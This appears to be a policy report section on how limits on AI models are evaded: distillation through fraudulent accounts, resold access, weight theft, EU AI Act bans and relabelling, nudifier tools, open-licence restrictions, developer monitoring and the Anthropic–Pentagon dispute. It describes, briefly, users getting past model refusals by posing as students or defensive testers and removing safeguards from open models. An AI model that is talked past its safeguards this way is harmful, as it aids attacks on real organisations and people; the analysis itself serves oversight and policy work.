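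The practical gap may be smaller for an attacker. The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, which an ordinary customer can't do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. An attacker might choose a somewhat weaker model that helps over a stronger one that refuses and reports the account.

### Distillation

Distillation lets a company copy some of a closed model's ability without its weights, by sending the model many questions and training a new model on the answers. An API usually returns only the finished text, not the probability the closed model gave to each possible word, so the new model learns less from each answer. The company can partly make up for this by asking the closed model to write out its reasoning or to grade the new model's attempts.

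OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and a developer can block an account that sends suspiciously many requests. Companies can avoid this by spreading their requests across many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might make in a few weeks. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Google reported a smaller campaign against its Gemini model the same month, with more than 100,000 prompts.

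On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026). Developers everywhere do distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the technique is not in itself illegal. The objection is to distilling a competitor's model through false accounts and in breach of the terms of use.

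In the same Reuters report, one American official said Washington regarded distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Anthropic's counts don't show how much the copying helped, but they do give a sense of its scale. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. Distillation on that scale cannot replace basic training, but teaching a trained model to reason takes far less data. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had done this for several smaller models with about 800,000 examples, mostly produced with its own R1 model. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about 16 times that number, while DeepSeek's 150,000 are less than a fifth of it. Copying from Claude could therefore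 have helped MiniMax a great deal and DeepSeek only a little, unless DeepSeek had many accounts that Anthropic never found or learned more from other companies' models.

### Resold access

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies that are more than half owned by firms from China or other excluded countries, wherever those companies operate.

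Resellers evade these limits by opening accounts abroad and relaying Chinese customers' requests through their own servers, so the developer sees what looks like a customer in, for example, Singapore. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic closed them. The network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to spot.

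Iraq's brokers used third countries in much the same way, but they needed a company, a bank and a shipping agent, while a reseller can open another account with a phone number and a means of payment. Stricter identity checks would make this harder, but they would also burden lawful customers, and checking the account holder's identity does not show who is behind each request.

### Theft

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need an account or a reseller to use it. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. That would fit on a portable hard drive, and sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about three hours. If the leading closed models are of similar size, a thief inside the network could copy one in a night.

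Developers can slow this down. Since May 2025 Anthropic has limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold its most protected weights. A limit of one megabit per second would stretch those three hours to about 130 days and give the company time to notice.

Few leaks or thefts of model weights are publicly known. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers for the benefit of China, but the stolen files did not include a model's weights. If a foreign intelligence service stole weights, the theft might never become public.

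### Encryption and AI models compared

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the controls on AI models with the encryption controls of the 1990s, which they say failed because people could copy software at almost no cost. EFF, which fought the encryption controls, argues that limits on access to AI models raise the same free-speech concerns. The comparison holds for open-weight models, because the United States cannot recall a file once Moonshot has published it, just as it could not recall PGP.

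The comparison with encryption holds less well for the cost of making a new product. In the 1990s a competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from published descriptions, and hundreds of foreign companies made or sold encryption products. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that training programmes for the leading models of 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and the 50 top-ranked models in the index they cite all come from the United States or China. A government therefore has far fewer developers to deal with, but it needs nearly all of them to cooperate, because once one developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can get a copy.

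Running a model is also harder than running PGP, which worked on an ordinary home computer. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill the memory of nearly 90 laptops with 16 gigabytes each. But a company can rent a suitable server, and smaller open-weight models run on a laptop.

The larger difference is that Fable's customers connected to a hosted model, while people who downloaded PGP kept the program for good. Hosting also lets a developer watch for misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state using its coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. The group had deceived the model into treating the work as defensive testing, and a few of the break-ins succeeded. If the group had been using downloaded weights, the developer could not have seen the attacks or cut off the attackers.

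The encryption controls were still useful to an intelligence agency, because most people abroad used the weak default software. The same approach is less promising against cyberattacks. A limit on the most popular AI model mainly affects ordinary customers, and the people the government worries about are the most likely to find an alternative.

Models also become outdated much faster than ciphers. A good 128-bit cipher from the 1990s is still secure, whereas a stolen model can soon be matched by models that cost less to train. Woodward and Rogoyski use an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $35 million a year later, even if computing got no cheaper. The more recent *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates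 that the computation needed falls sixfold each year, which would reduce the cost to about $17 million.

This makes an old copy much less valuable to a company that wants to compete with the newest models, but it matters less to a criminal. The AI-assisted attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, and a model that can exploit those today will still be able to next year.

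## AI uses from 2024 to 2026: banned applications, licence terms and military limits

Export controls restrict who may have an AI model. The European Union has instead banned certain uses of AI, and developers forbid others in their licences and contracts. Sellers can get round such a ban by describing a product differently or moving it to a new web address. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can ignore such a ban, because nobody monitors how they use it. When Anthropic limited what the US military could do with its models, the military openly rejected the limits and turned to competitors.

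### The banned practices in the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists the banned practices. The first eight bans in the table have applied since 2 February 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* added the last two, which have applied since 2 December 2026.

| Banned practice | Main conditions and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Only if it distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm |
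| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | The same |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or personality | Only if the score leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building face recognition databases from indiscriminately collected images | No exception |
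| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allowed for medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer race, religion, politics, union membership or sexuality | Allowed for labelling lawfully acquired data |
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Allowed, with authorisation, to find certain victims, prevent grave threats and locate suspects in listed serious crimes |
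| Making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person | Allowed with that person's explicit consent |
| Making child sexual abuse material | Narrow exceptions, such as police work and safety testing |

The Act's general exemption for national security applies to these bans too, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out.

Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million can be fined at most €70,000.

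National authorities do most of the enforcing, and they started slowly. A year after the first bans took effect, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any action under them. It called the enforcement powers "highly scattered". Denmark, for example, divides enforcement of Article 5 among its digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), its data protection authority and its courts administration, according to the agency's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. The agency completed its first inspections in September 2026, according to its *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). Austria had still not named an authority in December 2026, according to the country's Green party (Grüne, 2026).

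The lack of cases doesn't prove that companies ignore the bans. Some may have withdrawn products before February 2025, and few would have sold social scoring openly in Europe anyway.

### A new label for the same measurement

A call centre breaks the ban on inferring emotions at work if it uses software that listens to its employees and tells managers who sounds frustrated. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Forbudt brug af AI* explains the ban's limits to Danish employers. The ban covers emotions such as joy, sorrow and embarrassment when software infers them from biometric data, such as a voice or facial expression. It doesn't cover tiredness or pain, which are physical states.

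The seller could therefore rename the frustration score a "fatigue score" and say it helps managers give people breaks. The software might still measure the same things, such as pitch, pace and pauses. The seller could also transcribe the calls and analyse only the words, since the European Commission's guidelines do not treat written text as biometric data. Or it could say that the software monitors the customers' moods, which the guidelines also allow, although the same recording contains the employee's voice.

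Such relabelling is tempting because the Act relies partly on the seller's description of the system. *Prohibited AI Practices*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, quotes the Act's definition of "intended purpose" as the use that the provider specifies in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The employer still breaks the law if it uses the "fatigue score" to find frustrated staff. To prove that, an inspector would have to see how managers act on the scores, or find out that the developer trained the software on recordings labelled "angry" and "calm". Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have an easier check, because they can compare the quantity of a chemical with its owner's stated purpose.

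Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment and that the Commission's guidelines are not binding. So a court could still reject some of these descriptions.

### The ban on undressing tools

Undressing tools, or "nudifiers", turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude image of the person in it. Small websites had sold this service for years. According to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026), Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, drew the most public attention when its users made large numbers of sexual images of real people, including children, in early 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

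Earlier laws mostly dealt with images after somebody had made them. American and British rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, according to Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*. The European ban is aimed at the tool. A provider may not offer an AI system in the EU in either of these cases:

- making the forbidden images is the system's intended purpose;
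- the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical changes, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

The second case deals with relabelling. A seller who calls an undressing tool a photo editor is still liable if it undresses people on request and nothing reliably stops it. This also brings general chatbots like Grok under the ban. The rule depends partly on what a system can do, but developers may build the capability if they keep it under control. Acceptable safeguards include filtering training data, refusing requests and checking the output.

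The rule for users depends only on purpose, so a "deployer" who uses a lawful system to make such images still breaks the law. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people engaged in a personal, non-professional activity, so the ban on use apparently does not cover a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home. Criminal law has to deal with such cases. A 2024 EU directive requires member states, by June 2027, to criminalise producing and then publishing such images where this is likely to cause serious harm.

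### Before and after

Courts, app stores and payment firms acted against undressing tools or related services before the EU did. The table combines figures from San Francisco's city attorney, the Tech Transparency Project (an American watchdog), the news site 404 Media, and Mantzarlis's *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026).

| Action | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco sues the operators of 16 sites, August 2024 | More than 200 million visits in six months | 10 sites offline or blocked in California by mid-2025 |
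| A payment firm drops Civitai, a site for sharing image models, May 2025 | Users openly shared models that imitate real people | Civitai banned such models; users put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face |
| Watchdog reports apps to Apple and Google, January 2026 | 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's | Apple said it had removed 28; Google suspended several |
| EU ban applies, December 2026 | Ten leading sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October | Nine of the ten still online on the first day |

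Each action removed something, but demand remained. San Francisco's 16 sites had averaged about 33 million visits a month, and in October 2026 the ten most-visited sites drew more than 38 million worldwide. The comparison is rough because the two groups of sites differ, but it doesn't suggest that the business had shrunk.

Only one leading nudification site disappeared when the EU ban began, and it was governed by Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This is weak evidence that the ban works on companies that European authorities can reach. Operators elsewhere can more easily ignore a fine.

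Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photograph without consent. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites mainly asked users to tick a box confirming that they had consent. The law requires explicit consent from the person in the picture, and sites made for this purpose are expected to collect it reliably, so a tick box is unlikely to be enough.

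The test has a legal weakness, because the ban covers only identifiable people and the picture showed no real person. An operator could claim that its software would have blocked a photograph of a real person. Mantzarlis therefore suggests giving regulators full access to the sites' image processing, or a legally protected way to test the sites with donated photographs.

According to *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, the European Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta, through which people find these tools, what they are doing to keep undressing apps off their services. Large companies with European offices are easier to fine than an anonymous website. But the sites also use mainstream companies' services to sign users in and deliver pages, and each of those companies would have to notice and refuse them.

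### New names for old services

A court order or a block usually applies to a particular web address, so an operator who loses one can register another for a few dollars and keep the same software, customer accounts and payment arrangements. App developers can similarly resubmit an app under another company's name. In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind a group of undressing apps called CrushAI, which had kept placing advertisements after Meta removed earlier ones. Eighteen months later Mantzarlis still found advertisements on Meta for the platform behind one of the leading sites.

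Shultz and colleagues describe another way customers find a service again. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including 46 women, linked to sexual deepfakes. Twenty-two appeared on "gateway" sites, which place a link to an undressing tool beside a politician's biography or portrait. If the tool closes, the gateway can link to another.

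Search engines also still listed pages for 26 members on defunct domains, some of which authorities had seized. The researchers found live manipulated images of only eight people, all women, so the headline figure of 50 overstates how many were shown in fake images. Many of the other results were leftover search entries for images that may never have existed.

### Image models at home

At least two of the leading sites sent photographs to a model labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. A customer with a good gaming computer can run such a model without the website. That leaves no account to close, payment to refuse or app to remove, and the photograph stays on the customer's computer.

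The developer can act only before release, for example by removing nude images from the training data. Stability AI did this for version 2 of its Stable Diffusion model in 2022, but many users complained and stayed with the older version, which they already had. People can also add the missing ability through further training. Researchers at Oxford counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate particular people, nearly all of them women. Together the models had been downloaded almost 15 million times by 2025, and most were on Civitai.

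Koever explains that under the new EU rules, someone who deliberately strips the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the altered version. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, had warned that making the original developers liable for every misuse would leave the market to a few large companies. The compromise holds the right person responsible, but an authority has to identify that person, and many people publish altered models under pseudonyms.

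The ban may still reduce the harm considerably. The Commission says app stores are often the main way people reach these tools, and a schoolchild who cannot find an app may not learn to install a model. A rule can affect most people because they use whatever is easiest to get, as with weak encryption in the 1990s.

### Forbidden uses in open licences

Developers of open-weight models can forbid certain uses in the licence, even where no law does. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT on an early Llama model. Their paper appeared that June, 16 months after the first Llama release. They trained the model further on only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. It is unclear whether the army used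 the tool.

Meta said that the Chinese army's use of Llama was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could not withdraw the model. Days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, so its ban on military use now applied to most users instead of all of them.

Users can avoid one developer's restrictions by switching to a model that has none, so later Chinese military projects had less need to break licence terms. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that allows any use. Reuters found in October 2025 that Chinese army tenders repeatedly mentioned DeepSeek, and the state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle that reportedly used DeepSeek's technology.

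There is no well-known case of a developer suing someone for putting open weights to a forbidden use. An American appeals court held in 2008 that the conditions in a free software licence can be enforced through copyright. But it isn't settled whether copyright protects a model's weights, since a computer calculates them. A developer would also have to discover the misuse, and the Chinese researchers were unusual in publishing theirs. Even if Meta had sued and won, a Chinese court would have had to enforce the judgment against its own country's army. Licence restrictions probably matter most to companies with lawyers and assets in the developer's country.

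*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that developers should instead remove personal data from the training data of commercial models, because it can help armies with surveillance and targeting. The paper also calls for keeping military AI separate from commercial models. Removing the data would work without licence terms or anyone monitoring use, but an army could train the model further on its own files, which the paper notes armies already do.

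### What monitoring catches

A developer that hosts its own model can enforce its terms directly, by reading or automatically scanning what customers ask. Such monitoring exposed an operation that OpenAI reported in February 2026, in which a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later returned for help editing progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools.

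Users also disguise their purpose. Google reported in November 2025 that people linked to China and Iran had got past refusals by posing as students or as participants in a hacking competition. The hackers Anthropic detected that September had claimed to be doing defensive testing. Real students and security professionals make many of the same requests, so a developer often learns little from a single request and more from patterns across many, such as an account that says it is testing one company's defences but keeps moving on to other companies.

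Banning an account may not prevent harm, because the user can open another. OpenAI disclosed in February 2026 that it had banned a Canadian user in June 2025 over violent content but had not told the police, because it saw no imminent threat. The user opened a second account and, eight months after the ban, carried out a mass shooting. Reporting more users to the police might prevent some attacks, but it would also draw police attention to many people who had only written something alarming.

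These reports contain only what the companies found and chose to publish. They show that monitoring can catch even state-backed users, but not what share it misses.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A $200 million deal between Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell apart when the department demanded unrestricted access to the company's models, according to SupplyChainBrain. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow two uses, which MeriTalk describes as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

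In late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The label normally applies to suppliers tied to adversaries such as China. The law concerns sabotage and spying intended to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" a system. Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026) noted that neither Trump's nor Hegseth's social media posts indicated that officials had found a risk of this kind.

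The formal notices reached Anthropic in March and relied on two different laws, so the company had to challenge them in two courts, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on 26 March. She found evidence that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

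The appeals court in Washington left the other designation in force on 8 April, although it thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). At a hearing in May, two of the three judges doubted that they could second-guess Hegseth, and suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)). MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reported that the department then reviewed its designation and upheld it.

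On 28 August Lin ruled that the designation before her was unlawful. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which made little sense if it feared sabotage. Her ruling did not by itself settle the case in Washington, because that case concerned a different law.

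### Who should set the limits

The government's best argument is that Anthropic's managers lack the democratic authority to limit military use of AI, because nobody elected them, whereas voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law. An officer in the middle of an operation also can't wait while a supplier decides whether a request fits its policy. Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* reports that the department considered the limits unnecessary because military policy and the law already covered both subjects.

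Existing rules do not fully rule out either use. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a review by senior officials, but it does not ban such weapons. American agencies can also lawfully buy large amounts of commercial data about their own citizens, which AI makes much easier to search. If the rules did exclude both uses, the department would have lost little by accepting the same limits in a contract. But a contract would have kept the limits in place if the government later changed its policy, which is presumably what each side cared about.

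Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons without a human. A manufacturer knows its product's weaknesses and commonly tells customers what it is unsuitable for. A company may also decline a sale, and the department could have bought from another supplier without labelling Anthropic a danger. A government can need the freedom to choose its suppliers, but that doesn't require the power to punish companies that refuse its terms.

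A supplier may be unable to enforce such limits. Anthropic told the court that it could not switch off or alter its models once they were running on the military's own closed systems. This undermines the fear of sabotage, but it also means that Anthropic could not have seen a breach of its terms there. To prevent or discover one, it would have relied on the model's trained refusals, the customer's honesty and perhaps a whistleblower.

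The Pentagon had other suppliers, so it did not need to break Anthropic's terms secretly. OpenAI and xAI accepted its conditions, and OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of Hegseth's declaration. OpenAI said the agreement respected much the same two limits, but the agreement allowed all lawful uses. If every leading developer had refused, the Pentagon would have had to accept the limits or develop its own model. Because two competitors were willing to sign, Anthropic's refusal mainly affected whose model the military would use.
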